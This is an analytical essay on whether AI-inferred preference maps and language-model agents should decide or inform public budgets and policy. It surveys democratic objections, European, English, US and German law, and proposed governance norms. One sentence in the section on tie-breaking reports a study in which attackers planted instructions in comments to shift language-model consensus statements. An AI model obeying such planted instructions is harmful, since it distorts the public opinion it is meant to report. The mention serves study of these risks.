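| Stand-in voters in a town budget | Local projects | Perhaps once a year | A town could ask each resident | Difficult after construction starts |
| Shareholder representatives | A company's policy | Hundreds of proposals a year | Investors could opt in | Sometimes possible at a later meeting |

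Small, recurring budgets are the closest public equivalent to the food case. A county that repairs hundreds of similar potholes could list the relevant features, let residents check the models of their priorities, and let an engineer overrule the result. A proportional rule could compensate neighbourhoods that lost an earlier round, and the county could correct errors the following month.

Participation would still take a lot of time. The four main sessions in Pittsburgh took each participant about four hours. If all 7,890 participants in Bowling Green did the same, they would spend more than 31,000 hours. Preference embeddings avoid most of this work by using a few comments and votes, so they may not be as accurate as the Pittsburgh models. If the county reduced the work by modelling only a few dozen volunteers, it would have to justify giving those people so much influence.

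Lee and colleagues argue that repetition also discourages strategic answers, because each model affects many decisions that nobody can foresee, so participants gain little by misstating their preferences. They say this still needs testing in practice. The argument fails for a single known decision. If residents know the county will use their models to decide on a bypass, someone who lives beside the route can answer every question about traffic and noise with the bypass in mind.

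Legislation is even further from these cases. A new law often depends on considerations that no earlier comparison included, it binds people who never agreed to a model, and it may last for decades. Advance consent might answer some objections to this use of models, but none of these trials asked people to accept a law they opposed after their own model had helped to pass it. The trials also had no equivalent of a legislature's power to amend a proposal. The models could rank the options they received, but they couldn't offer a compromise that would win over the losing side.

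## The case for and against binding use

Defenders of binding use usually start from the faults of elections. An election offers a few parties or candidates, each with a bundle of positions, so a citizen who likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy can't vote for both. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which software agents would learn citizens' views and let them take part in far more decisions. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo imagine each citizen controlling her own agent, which could vote on her behalf, rather than a single AI politician that listens to everyone.

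### The strongest case for it

Elections give only a rough idea of what people want, and their results depend on the voting rule. In many American local elections, fewer than a third of eligible residents vote. Between elections, officials make hundreds of decisions by guessing what the public would accept, often from a few letters and a poorly attended meeting. A model of residents' preferences could cover all of these decisions and include people who never attend meetings. If its predictions were more accurate than officials' guesses, a county that refused to use it would deny its residents influence.

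Some evidence suggests that models can make such guesses. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports that six language models trained on the choices of half the volunteers correctly predicted about 70 to 77% of the other half's choices. When predicting which of Lula's proposals left-wing volunteers would choose, all six were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for a rule that assumes people follow their own side's programme. The models also correctly predicted about 65 to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where party loyalty is no guide.

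In their proposal for shareholder voting, Fulay and colleagues take seriously the worry that people who hand decisions to AI will gradually lose influence and understanding. But they argue that because small investors rarely vote, an agent could give them more influence than they have now, and its explanations might lead some of them to participate. An agent could do the same for a resident who has never heard of the planning commission.

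This case is most convincing for small decisions on which nobody would otherwise consult the public, and weaker when a county could survey people. In the Brazilian study, adding predictions to a random 5% sample raised the R² between its preferences and the whole group's from about 30% to 75%. But that sample was only about 13 of the 267 participants, and a county could survey 1,000 people. If they each made about 33 comparisons, as the Brazilians did, each of the 67 proposals would come up nearly 1,000 times, and predictions could add little. With the 3,940 ideas from Bowling Green, each would come up about 17 times, and a model might help a lot. Binding decisions usually involve short lists, for which surveys work well.

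People also had less control over the Brazilian agents than the word "agent" suggests. The agents predicted a volunteer's choices from facts such as her age, education and political orientation, so two people with the same profile would get the same predictions. If a volunteer changed her mind about privatisation but her profile stayed the same, her agent's vote would not change. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) also describes this work as far short of real digital twins for political representation.

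Uneven accuracy can also reverse a majority. All six models were more accurate for liberal and college-educated volunteers. Suppose 55% of a town's residents want a tax cut and 45% want a new bus route, and a model correctly predicts the preferences of 65% of the first group and 80% of the second. It would then predict about 55% support for the bus route. Gudiño-Rosero, who is sympathetic to augmented democracy, concludes that designers have to ask for whom an agent is accurate as well as how accurate it is.

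### A collective will that depends on the procedure

Revel and Pénigaud consider the defenders' question of why, if voting is imperfect and depends on procedure, it should not be replaced with something that captures people's preferences in more detail. They direct most of their answer at language models. A reworded abstract of their article, which The Living Library reproduces, is more tentative about the benefits. It asks how far such tools "might serve as discovery tools", but keeps the warning against binding decisions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2025), which announced a seminar by Revel, warns more narrowly of "binding decisions without reflection".

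There is no collective will for a model to measure. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which four voters rank three options A-B-C, two rank them B-C-A, and one ranks them C-B-A. Option A wins a plurality vote with four first places, but B wins the Borda count by nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, and the rankings don't show which winner the group really wants. People's answers can also depend on which options are available and whether they vote in secret. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that every account of what the people want is an approximation that citizens must be able to question.

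Better accuracy wouldn't solve this problem, since the example assumes perfect knowledge of all seven rankings. The problem applies to ballots and polls as well as to simple published maps and language models, so it doesn't show that a map would be a worse basis for decisions than an election. It does remove one argument for binding use, that people should obey a map because it shows what the public wants. Binding use would have to be justified on the grounds that the map is a good procedure, as it is for elections.

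### Rules that citizens can understand

Revel and Pénigaud argue that legitimate power rests on informed consent, so the rules for transferring power have to be evident to everyone, and everyone has to know that they are. Counting one vote per person meets this standard because anybody can see that it treats people as equals. A language model that infers how much each person values each option doesn't meet it, because people don't understand how the model works and so can't consent to its use.

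The strength of this objection depends heavily on the software. In their own comparison of methods, Revel and Pénigaud rate polls, Polis, Remesh and Community Notes as interpretable, the Habermas Machine as "somewhat" interpretable, and the language-model summaries they favour as not interpretable. The objection is fairly weak against a linear map drawn from published votes, since a local newspaper could repeat the calculation. The embedding that Blair and colleagues built is harder to defend. Anyone can apply its projection, but nobody can explain to a resident why the encoder placed her sentence about traffic where it did, and this would still be true if the encoder made fewer mistakes.

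A strict reading of the standard would also rule out some elections. Few Irish voters could explain exactly how their system transfers surplus votes between candidates, but they can rely on rival parties to watch the count and challenge mistakes. A fairer requirement is that people a citizen trusts can check the result and trace it back to something she did. Ballots meet both parts, as does a map that counts only votes people cast. An embedding that fills in missing votes fails the second part.

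### Equal control

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a democratic state needs a system of control in which citizens share equally. Revel and Pénigaud argue that nobody can verify whether a language model has treated every contribution equally.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest a way to respond, although their subject is public control of AI, not preference maps. They treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome, and propose judging it by the formal requirements that theorists apply to voting rules. Auditors could test a preference map this way without understanding the software's inner workings. They could swap two residents' comments and check that the outcome stayed the same, or change a comment from opposing a project to supporting it and check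 that the project did no worse.

A system could pass both tests and still give people unequal control. Suppose a model is right about a resident 78% of the time, whether she prefers the park or the library. If she switches from the park to the library, the chance that her predicted vote goes to the library rises from 22% to 78%, or by 56 percentage points. With a ballot it would rise from 0 to 100%, so in that sense she has 0.56 of a vote. A neighbour whom the model gets right 90% of the time has 0.8 of a vote, and one whom it gets right 60% of the time has 0.2. The Brazilian volunteers would have had none, since changing their minds wouldn't have changed their agents' predictions.

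Even a fully transparent map can give residents unequal influence. Suppose ten residents are placed on a line, with a park at 0 and a bypass at 2. Nine are at 0.8, slightly closer to the park, and the tenth is at 4. The total squared distance is 21.8 for the park and 17.0 for the bypass, so a rule that minimises this total builds the bypass, although nine of the ten prefer the park. A defender could reply that the tenth resident cares more, but nobody has established that distances on the map measure how much people care. Residents could also gain influence by writing more extreme comments.

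The county could prevent this by giving each resident one predicted vote for the nearer project. Better accuracy would then narrow the remaining differences in control, so this objection weakens as the technology improves. The objection is much weaker against ballots, because every ballot has the same weight. A poll gives no control to people outside its sample, but this matters less when the poll is not binding.

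### Someone to answer for the decision

Revel and Pénigaud also argue that a language model can't be accountable for its output. It can produce a plausible justification for almost any result, but it has no stable commitments and faces no consequences if it is wrong. Officials and judges sometimes give dishonest reasons, but others can hold them to the principles they claim to follow.

Ballots can't be held accountable either, and a referendum produces a result without reasons. The objection therefore makes more sense as a demand that some person or institution be accountable, rather than every part of the decision procedure. A county could meet this demand by making an official responsible for whatever result the map produces. But it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a result she couldn't refuse, and if she could refuse it, the map would no longer be the sole basis for the decision.

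Someone also has to make separate decisions fit together. Suppose Ann wants a library but no new road, Ben wants the road but no library, and Cam wants both and would raise taxes to pay for them. Each project has a majority of two to one, but the same majority opposes raising enough tax for both. Christian List and Pettit have studied this kind of contradiction in detail. Defenders of augmented democracy dislike having policies bundled together, but deciding them separately can produce such contradictions. A series of referendums has the same problem, whereas a council that writes the whole budget has to settle the contradiction and can explain how it did so.

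Revel and Pénigaud connect accountability to a right to a human decision, citing a 2020 article by the legal scholar Aziz Huq. Huq was sceptical of such a right and thought people might do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The right to a human decision is most persuasive as a moral claim when a decision singles someone out. A resident whose house stands in the path of a bypass can reasonably ask to put her case to someone with the power to move the route. An accurate map of everyone's preferences would not give her that hearing. A choice between a park and a library singles nobody out, and people don't normally think every voter is owed a personal hearing about it.

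### Deference to a better judge

Revel and Pénigaud's last objection concerns what would happen if people believed the software understood their interests better than they did. They compare this to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Citizens can accept a wiser person's authority and still govern themselves, as long as they can withdraw their consent. If everyone considered a system superintelligent, they might no longer feel qualified to disagree with it, and might stop thinking their own claims counted.

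This objection applies mainly to more advanced systems, since nobody is likely to think that a table of distances is wiser than the public. But a simple map can lead to a different kind of deference. An official can tell an objector that the map already includes her and shows her in favour. Revel and Pénigaud warn that anyone who claims to embody the people's will perfectly can dismiss opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. Greater accuracy makes this problem worse, because it is harder to dispute a map that is usually right.

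Winners of referendums make similar claims, but only about the question on the ballot, and the losing side can ask for another vote. An official with a preference embedding could make such claims about any question she typed in.

Gudiño-Rosero warns of a related danger, political deskilling, in which citizens who trust their agents may stop trying to understand what they are voting on. *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, from DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, classes agents trained on people's stated preferences as competing with self-reflection, and tools that prompt people to put their own values into words as supporting it. Fulay and colleagues hope that agents could make people more engaged. Nobody seems to have measured either effect over several years of real decisions, so deskilling is weak grounds for a ban but a good reason for a trial to track what participants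 know.

### Casting a vote and being predicted

If a model predicted everyone's vote perfectly, the outcome would be the same as in an election, but nobody would have voted. Casting a vote is an act, like signing a contract, and it has its effect because the person chose to do it. A friend may be certain that a woman will accept a job, but the employer can't treat the friend's forecast as her acceptance.

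Voters also don't always vote for the option they prefer. One person votes for her second choice to keep out her third. Another supports the project her neighbours need more than she does, and someone else leaves the question blank in protest. A model could learn to predict these choices too, but it would then be predicting how people would use a vote that the county had taken away from them.

Elections bind people who didn't vote, so a binding decision can't require an act from every person it affects. It may require only that they all had a fair chance to act. Predicting a non-voter's preference and counting it as her vote doesn't give her that chance, and it also removes her option to abstain.

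The county can know that a predicted result is identical to the result of a vote only if it also holds the vote. Preferences change, so even a model that was perfect last year needs checking against new votes. Someone who cares only about outcomes might argue that people lose nothing if the result is identical, but even then prediction can only reduce the number of votes, not replace voting altogether.

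This objection applies to a simple map as much as to a language model, and more accurate predictions would not remove it. It also applies to binding polls but not to ballots. It is therefore the clearest reason for treating predicted preferences differently from votes. One important limit is that a person can choose to let a model act for her.

### Delegation, defaults and ties

Under revocable delegation, a citizen authorises a model to vote for her and can withdraw that authority at any time. Authorising the model is an act, so this largely answers the objection about predicted votes. For the authority to remain meaningful, she would need to see the predicted vote and be able to change it before it counted. Correcting the model afterwards, as Fulay and colleagues propose for investors, may be enough for a fund that casts hundreds of votes a year, but it comes too late for a single vote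 on a bypass.

Delegation doesn't solve the problem of people who don't take part. If residents signed up for agents as rarely as investors joined Vanguard's pilot, only the 2% who did would gain influence. A county would then be tempted to enrol everybody automatically and let people opt out.

Automatic enrolment relies on silence, which is poor evidence of consent. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. The opt-out default therefore matched what most people chose without a default. But many of those who stayed silent under one default would also have stayed silent under the opposite one, so their silence is weak evidence of what they want.

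A county could also make the map's choice the default decision, which would take effect unless enough residents objected. Similarly, in Switzerland, 50,000 citizens can force a referendum on a national law that parliament has passed if they sign within 100 days. The Swiss default, however, comes from elected representatives who debated the law and can lose their seats over it. If the default came from a map, objectors would have to organise against a proposal that nobody had defended in public. The arrangement would be easier to justify if the council had to adopt the proposal first, but then the council would be making the decision.

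Even a map that only breaks ties has as much power as a member of the council. If eight members each vote for or against by tossing a coin, they will tie 27% of the time, and the map will then decide. A ninth member's vote would also decide the outcome only when the other eight split evenly.

The council may also tie on questions that divide the public evenly, where a small error in the map can change the result. In Gudiño-Rosero's study of language models that write consensus statements, attackers who planted instructions in a comment similarly changed the result most often when opinion was closely balanced. A map should break ties, if at all, only when its margin is much larger than its known error. For the remaining ties, a coin toss has the advantage that nobody will mistake its result for public opinion.

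### Advice that officials must answer

The remaining option is to leave the decision with officials but require them to respond to the map in public. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, argues that the main problem with AI-supported deliberation is that governments can ignore even overwhelming public agreement "without consequence". Better maps can't address that problem, but a duty to respond would create a small consequence. A council that rejected an idea with broad support would have to give its reasons, and residents could judge them at the next election.

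If officials have to explain themselves only when they depart from the map, following it will be less work, and busy officials will follow it more often than they otherwise would. Requiring reasons in both cases removes this difference, provided that "the map supports it" doesn't count as a reason, but it also takes staff time. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation. A council also needs to be able to check a map to respond to it properly.

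### When advice decides in practice

Officials who are free to reject a recommendation may almost never do so, which makes it nearly binding in practice. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. It attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of how supervisors would react.

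People don't always defer to algorithms. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges changed their decisions at first but then drifted back towards their old habits. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

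The most relevant difference between the Polish and Kentucky cases is probably that judges have high status and are used to making up their own minds, while the clerks had little time and some reason to fear disagreeing. Council members are independent like the judges but often as short of time as the clerks. None of these studies involved a preference map, which might be harder to reject because it is presented as showing what voters want.

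Officials may also use advice selectively. In the second Dutch experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern didn't appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory software in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful.

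Revel and Pénigaud warn of a related misuse, where officials decide first and then use the software's output to justify the decision. Maps make this easy because they have many reasonable settings. Suppose an official favours the riverfront project and can choose among five defensible analyses, each with an independent 30% chance of supporting it. The chance that at least one supports it is 83%. Analyses of the same votes would not be fully independent, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 30%. A resident who sees only the published analysis could not tell it from honest advice.

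A high rate of agreement between officials and the map doesn't prove that they defer to it, because they may have reached the same conclusions independently. A county could test for deference by asking council members to record a provisional choice, then showing the map to a randomly chosen half of them. If that half moved towards the map much more than the others did, the map would be influencing decisions. The county could also check whether those members had read anything else in the meantime. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with a preference embedding.

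### Sole basis or one input

The objections have different consequences for the two kinds of use:

| Objection | As the sole basis of a binding decision | As one input among several |
|---|---|---|
| The collective will depends on the procedure | Doesn't exclude it, but removes its claim to special authority | Officials shouldn't present it as what the people want |
| Citizens can't understand the rule | Excludes an embedding built on a text encoder, but not every map of real votes | Allows it if officials can defend the decision without it |
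| Control is unequal | Excludes it at current accuracy | Restricts it where the map removes options |
| Nobody answers for the result | Excludes it | Allows it if an official gives her own reasons |
| People defer to it | A strong reason against it, especially for advanced systems | Restricts it where officials lack the time or independence to disagree |
| A prediction isn't a vote | Excludes it unless people have authorised the model | Allows it if officials don't report predictions as votes |

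Together, these objections are enough to exclude a preference embedding as the sole basis for a public decision that people can't opt out of. The exclusion should stand even if error rates fall, because more accurate models would make unequal control less serious, but their predictions still wouldn't be votes and residents would still have no one to hold responsible.

The arguments about consent and authorisation are much weaker when all the members of a group have chosen to use such a system and can leave. A housing cooperative could reasonably let a map choose the colour of its stairwell if everyone had agreed to this and could call a vote instead.

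The embedding faces fewer objections when it is only one input to a decision, and most of them concern how officials use it. The exception is when it is used to set the agenda. If a proposal is left off the shortlist because of the embedding, that outcome is effectively binding on the residents who wanted the proposal, since officials never have to give a reason for rejecting it and those residents may never learn that the embedding was the reason.

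## Rules that would limit use in public decisions

No law in Europe or the United States seems to deal directly with a government that infers people's preferences and uses them to decide something for everyone. Three European instruments come close, but their drafters were addressing other problems, such as unfair decisions about individuals and interference in elections.

### What European law covers

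The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 generally bars organisations from letting software alone make a decision about someone, for instance by profiling her, if the decision has legal consequences for her or affects her about as seriously. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards.

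Article 22 concerns decisions about an individual, such as refusing her a loan. A budget that funds a library instead of a park affects everyone in the city but isn't a decision about any one of them, so Article 22 probably wouldn't apply even if software set the budget. It would be more likely to apply if software chose whose land the city took for a bypass, and it might still apply if an official approved every recommendation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score.

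Other parts of the GDPR may matter more. Organisations may process data on political opinions only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection also covers sensitive facts inferred from other data. A preference embedding infers opinions, so a city that could link positions in it to identifiable residents would probably need one of those grounds, and residents could ask to see their data and have errors corrected. These rights end if the data are truly anonymous. Deleting the link between people and positions protects residents' privacy but also prevents them from correcting their own positions.

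Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, an early compromise draft among member states dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations on the final text come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the existing article applies until they finish. The UK has replaced its version with four new articles, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. These keep the strictest limits for decisions that use sensitive data, including political opinions.

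The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements, including risk assessment and human oversight, for AI systems with uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

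The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system falls under the election entry only if its provider intends it to influence voting or the result, and if people are directly exposed to its output. Local votes count as well as national ones. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Here is how the draft would probably apply to preference embeddings, which it doesn't mention:

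| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Telling voters which party is closest to their views | High-risk, like the Commission's example of voter advice applications |
| Describing public opinion in a neutral report | Not high-risk, like the Commission's example of opinion research |
| Choosing the options for a local referendum | Unclear |
| Choosing which projects a council funds, with no popular vote | Not high-risk under this entry, because there is no election or referendum |

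The referendum case is unclear because the guidelines accept that someone can influence an outcome before voting starts, for instance by redrawing constituencies. A shortlist can also do this, but the city might reply that it only meant to shorten the ballot. Voters would also see the finished ballot but perhaps not the software's output.

Oddly, software that advises a voter therefore has to meet more requirements than software that replaces her vote. The Commission could probably correct this without a new act, since it can add uses to the list within existing areas, which include democratic processes. EPD suggests another approach, in which the status of software for analysing voters would depend on whether its output is used in attempts to influence them. Regulators could similarly classify opinion maps by what officials do with them.

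The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must take measures to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, and to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. These requirements come closest to the subject, but each country chooses its own measures. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council members, have done so.

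A city could therefore choose which projects to fund by adding up distances in a preference embedding without breaching Article 22 or the AI Act's entry on elections. The treaty would leave the matter to national law.

### Older duties that may do more

Courts in several countries have long ruled on what it means to listen to the public or count its votes properly. None of the rulings below involved a preference embedding, so we can only infer how they would apply to one.

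In England, a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent set four requirements for public consultations. A public body must consult while it can still change its plans, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in 2014 when it ruled against another London borough, Haringey, which had asked residents about cutting help with council tax bills without mentioning alternatives such as raising the tax or using reserves.

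A council using an embedding would probably have to tell people that software would use their comments to estimate their views on other questions, or it wouldn't have given them enough information. It is harder to judge whether the council would have considered the responses conscientiously. Councillors don't have to read every response. In 2005 the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister can rely on officials to sift the evidence, as long as they tell him enough to make an informed decision. But a map showing that 62% of respondents are closer to the library than to the park contains none of their reasons. If councillors saw nothing else, a court might well find that they hadn't considered the responses properly.

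English law also expects public bodies to keep an open mind when they use a discretionary power. The Local Government Act 1972 lets councils delegate decisions to committees, staff and other councils, but it doesn't mention software. A council that promised to accept whatever the map produced would risk a legal challenge.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to invite comments on most proposed rules and to consider the relevant material they receive. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that they must also respond to significant comments. A comment's significance depends much more on its content than on how many people agree with it. Suppose an agency receives 9,000 comments on a bridge standard, and one engineer shows that bridges built to it would fail in soft soil. An embedding that worked as intended would place her among hundreds of other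 opponents, and a summary of that group could easily omit her point. The agency could use the embedding to sort the comments, but it would still have to find hers and answer it. In 2024 the Supreme Court paused a federal air pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection.

This duty wouldn't help residents when a city divides its budget, because the Act covers only federal agencies. Even for those agencies, it exempts rules on grants, benefits and contracts from the comment process.

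Germany has the strictest standard. On 3 March 2009 its Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the voting computers that about two million people had used in the 2005 federal election. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election, including how the result is determined, reliably and without expert knowledge. Official testing of the machines could not replace this check. The court let the election result stand because it had no evidence of errors. It did not rule out electronic voting that citizens can verify, for instance with a paper record.

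The ruling is about elections, so a German city could still use a map in an ordinary consultation. If a map replaced an election or referendum, the standard would almost certainly exclude a preference embedding, because even experts can't fully explain its placements. The standard might even exclude a map made only from real votes, since most citizens could check a count of votes for each project but couldn't repeat the map's calculation.

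### Eight norms

Several researchers and organisations have proposed norms that would help to fill the gap, but none of them has proposed a complete set for preference embeddings. The following list is a synthesis:

| Norm | Failure it addresses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| No decision rests on the map alone | The map is wrong about many people, and nobody answers for the result | Blair and colleagues, Revel and Pénigaud |
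| Organisers publish the data, software and settings | Outsiders can't check the result | Weinberg, extended here to settings |
| Every claim links to the original statements and votes | A summary omits or distorts what people wrote | Reboot Democracy |
| Organisers rerun the analysis with other reasonable settings | An official picks the settings that favour a project | Synthesis, building on Gelauff's advice to organisers |
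| Organisers report error rates for each group | A good average hides poor accuracy for a minority | Synthesis, building on Gudiño-Rosero |
| People can see and correct their own positions | The software misreads someone | Synthesis, building on Weinberg and Reboot Democracy |
| A named official gives written reasons | Officials hide behind the software | Synthesis, building on Revel and Pénigaud and on the public-law duties |
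| People with the authority to decide hold a real vote before anything binds | Officials treat predictions as votes | Synthesis |

The vote in the last norm could be a ballot of all residents, a recorded vote of the elected council, or a vote by a citizens' assembly with the legal power to decide. In each case people would vote on the final proposals, knowing what they were deciding.

Some of these rules work only if organisers apply them at the right time. An official who chooses the alternative settings after seeing the results can pick only those that give the same outcome. Organisers should publish the full list of settings before voting closes and report the result of every run.

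Correction also has to happen before the results reach decision-makers. Weinberg, who writes for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, wants organisers to send AI-written summaries back to participants to check before then. He also wants people to have a way to seek redress if a summary misrepresents them. For an embedding, this would mean letting residents check the groups and predictions as well as the text.

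Publishing the data can conflict with privacy. Someone who writes about the broken streetlight outside her house may be easy to identify. Votes can identify people too. There are 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, so a neighbour who knew how she had voted on ten ideas could often find her record in a published file and read the rest of her votes. A city could reduce this risk by publishing only the counts for each group and giving the individual records to independent auditors, though fewer people could then check the map.

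Weinberg proposes disqualifying AI tools from public use unless independent trials show that they preserve dissenting and rare contributions about as well as people who summarise without AI. To test a map, testers could add 20 comments on a rare concern to a file of 10,000 and see whether readers of the map learn of it. The comparison with people is fair but takes a lot of work, since someone has to read all 10,000 comments. The test may also be too easy to pass if tired human readers overlook rare concerns as well.

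No norm on the list makes the participants representative. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) points out that better analysis doesn't make an unrepresentative group representative. The post is fairly positive about using AI tools to set a direction or explore options, but more doubtful about using them for hard final choices, where it considers the involvement of people with very specific interests essential. An organiser can at least publish how participants compare with the population by age, district and language, so that readers know whose opinions the map covers.

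### How much authority to hand over

The list says little about how far a government may go in letting the public decide. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a scale for this, the Democracy Levels Framework. They designed it for decisions about AI, such as the rules a company sets for its chatbot, and took inspiration from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Their term for whoever holds power at the start, such as a company or a government, is the unilateral authority. The last column adapts the scale to a city budget:

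| Level | What the democratic process does | City budget |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The council decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which chooses when to consult and how to use the results | The council consults residents and writes the budget |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance | A residents' assembly writes a spending plan, and the council may reject it on published grounds |
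| L3 | Produces a decision that binds, as long as it is feasible and within its remit | The assembly's plan takes effect |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and binds | A new assembly meets whenever the fund exceeds $1 million |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes | Residents' bodies set the rules for future assemblies |

A high level doesn't make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues put the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, though the board wasn't designed to be representative. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform the company, which puts them at L1. The framework therefore adds 13 measures of quality, including whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, and whether the process resists manipulation and can be understood and verified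 by outsiders. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels with a poor process risks binding an organisation to a bad decision.

They don't assess preference embeddings, but an embedding would do badly on several of these measures. It doesn't require participants to learn anything or talk to each other, drafters may be able to exploit its sensitivity to wording, and outsiders can't fully explain its output. That would limit it to L1. The same city could reasonably give more authority to a well-run assembly, even if it used the embedding as one tool, because the levels apply to the whole process.

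Revel co-wrote both this framework and the warning against basing binding decisions on AI. The two positions are compatible because the framework's processes mostly involve a representative group of people who study a question and decide it themselves, whereas an embedding infers what people would prefer.

Legal limits may also keep a city from reaching L3. One of the 13 measures is whether an authority is technically and legally able to bind itself. An English council that has to keep an open mind would probably fail this measure. The council could commit to L2 more easily, because it would keep the right to reject the plan.

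### Where the guidance differs

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published non-binding standards that cover parts of the problem. Under its 2020 principles for deliberative processes, the authority in charge should commit publicly to responding to or acting on recommendations, then report on progress. Participants should meet in person for at least four full days unless organisers can justify less. Under the OECD's separate AI principles, updated in 2024, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. Neither document has specific rules for opinion maps. Weinberg writes that AI in public deliberation, unlike election technology, has almost no standards, and that the OECD is one of the bodies that could set them.

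In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a DemocracyNext paper, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) judge AI tools by whether people can still deliberate when the tool is taken away. Chwalisz led the OECD's work on citizen participation from 2018 to 2022. They sort automation by what it takes away from participants. Transcription and translation take away almost nothing. A first draft of a summary does some of the participants' thinking for them, which may be worthwhile if they then question and revise the draft. Handing over the whole task of making sense of a discussion defeats the purpose of the discussion.

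By this standard, whether an embedding is acceptable depends on where in the process it is used. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of visualisations that use embeddings to let a group explore its own arguments, but they object to feeding transcripts to a language model and telling the group that the result is "what you said". A city would meet this standard if it showed its map to residents for debate, but not if it sent the map straight to the budget office.

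Weinberg disagrees most with Chwalisz and colleagues about scale. He sees great value in software that can organise the contributions of tens of thousands of people, and says that some topics need analysis that only AI can do at that scale. He wants certification and trained public staff to control the risks. Chwalisz and colleagues worry that a tool could pass every accuracy test and still leave citizens less capable. Weinberg's approach seems more practical for 10,000 written comments on a land-use plan, since no group could read them all, but there is little reason to automate the work that 50 people came to an assembly to do.

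They also differ from the German court about who should be able to check the software. Weinberg wants participants to be able to see how organisers categorised and weighted their contributions, but doesn't require full technical explainability. That is reasonable for advisory results, but the court's standard is better for binding ones, because the losing side may refuse to trust certified experts.

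These documents differ widely on binding decisions. Ovadya and colleagues treat binding processes as a goal for organisations that are ready for them, while the OECD accepts a public commitment to respond. Blair and colleagues would not allow any binding decision to be based on a preference embedding. The documents differ mostly on how much power to give people who deliberate, and none recommends letting software bind the public with predicted votes.

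### What the rules would cost

Measuring error by group is probably the most expensive technical requirement. Suppose a model correctly predicts which of two projects a person prefers about 78% of the time. To measure that rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, organisers need one answer each from about 260 people in every large group. In a consultation with 100,000 participants in six large groups, they would have to contact about 1,600 people, or under 2% of participants. With 3,000 participants in six equal groups, they would have to contact about 170 people per group, or a third of all participants. A small city could ask the same people about several projects, but it might do better to skip the predictions and ask everyone to vote.

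Written reasons take time as well. If staff spent ten minutes explaining each of 880 rejections, they would need almost 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. They could save time by giving one explanation for a group of similar ideas, as long as the people who proposed them could object to the grouping.

As a rough guess, a correction period, reruns, a final vote and written reasons would together add about two months. That delay is acceptable for an annual budget but too long for deciding where to put people after a flood. In an emergency, officials should decide under their ordinary powers and answer for the decision later. They shouldn't treat a map as public consent just because one is available.

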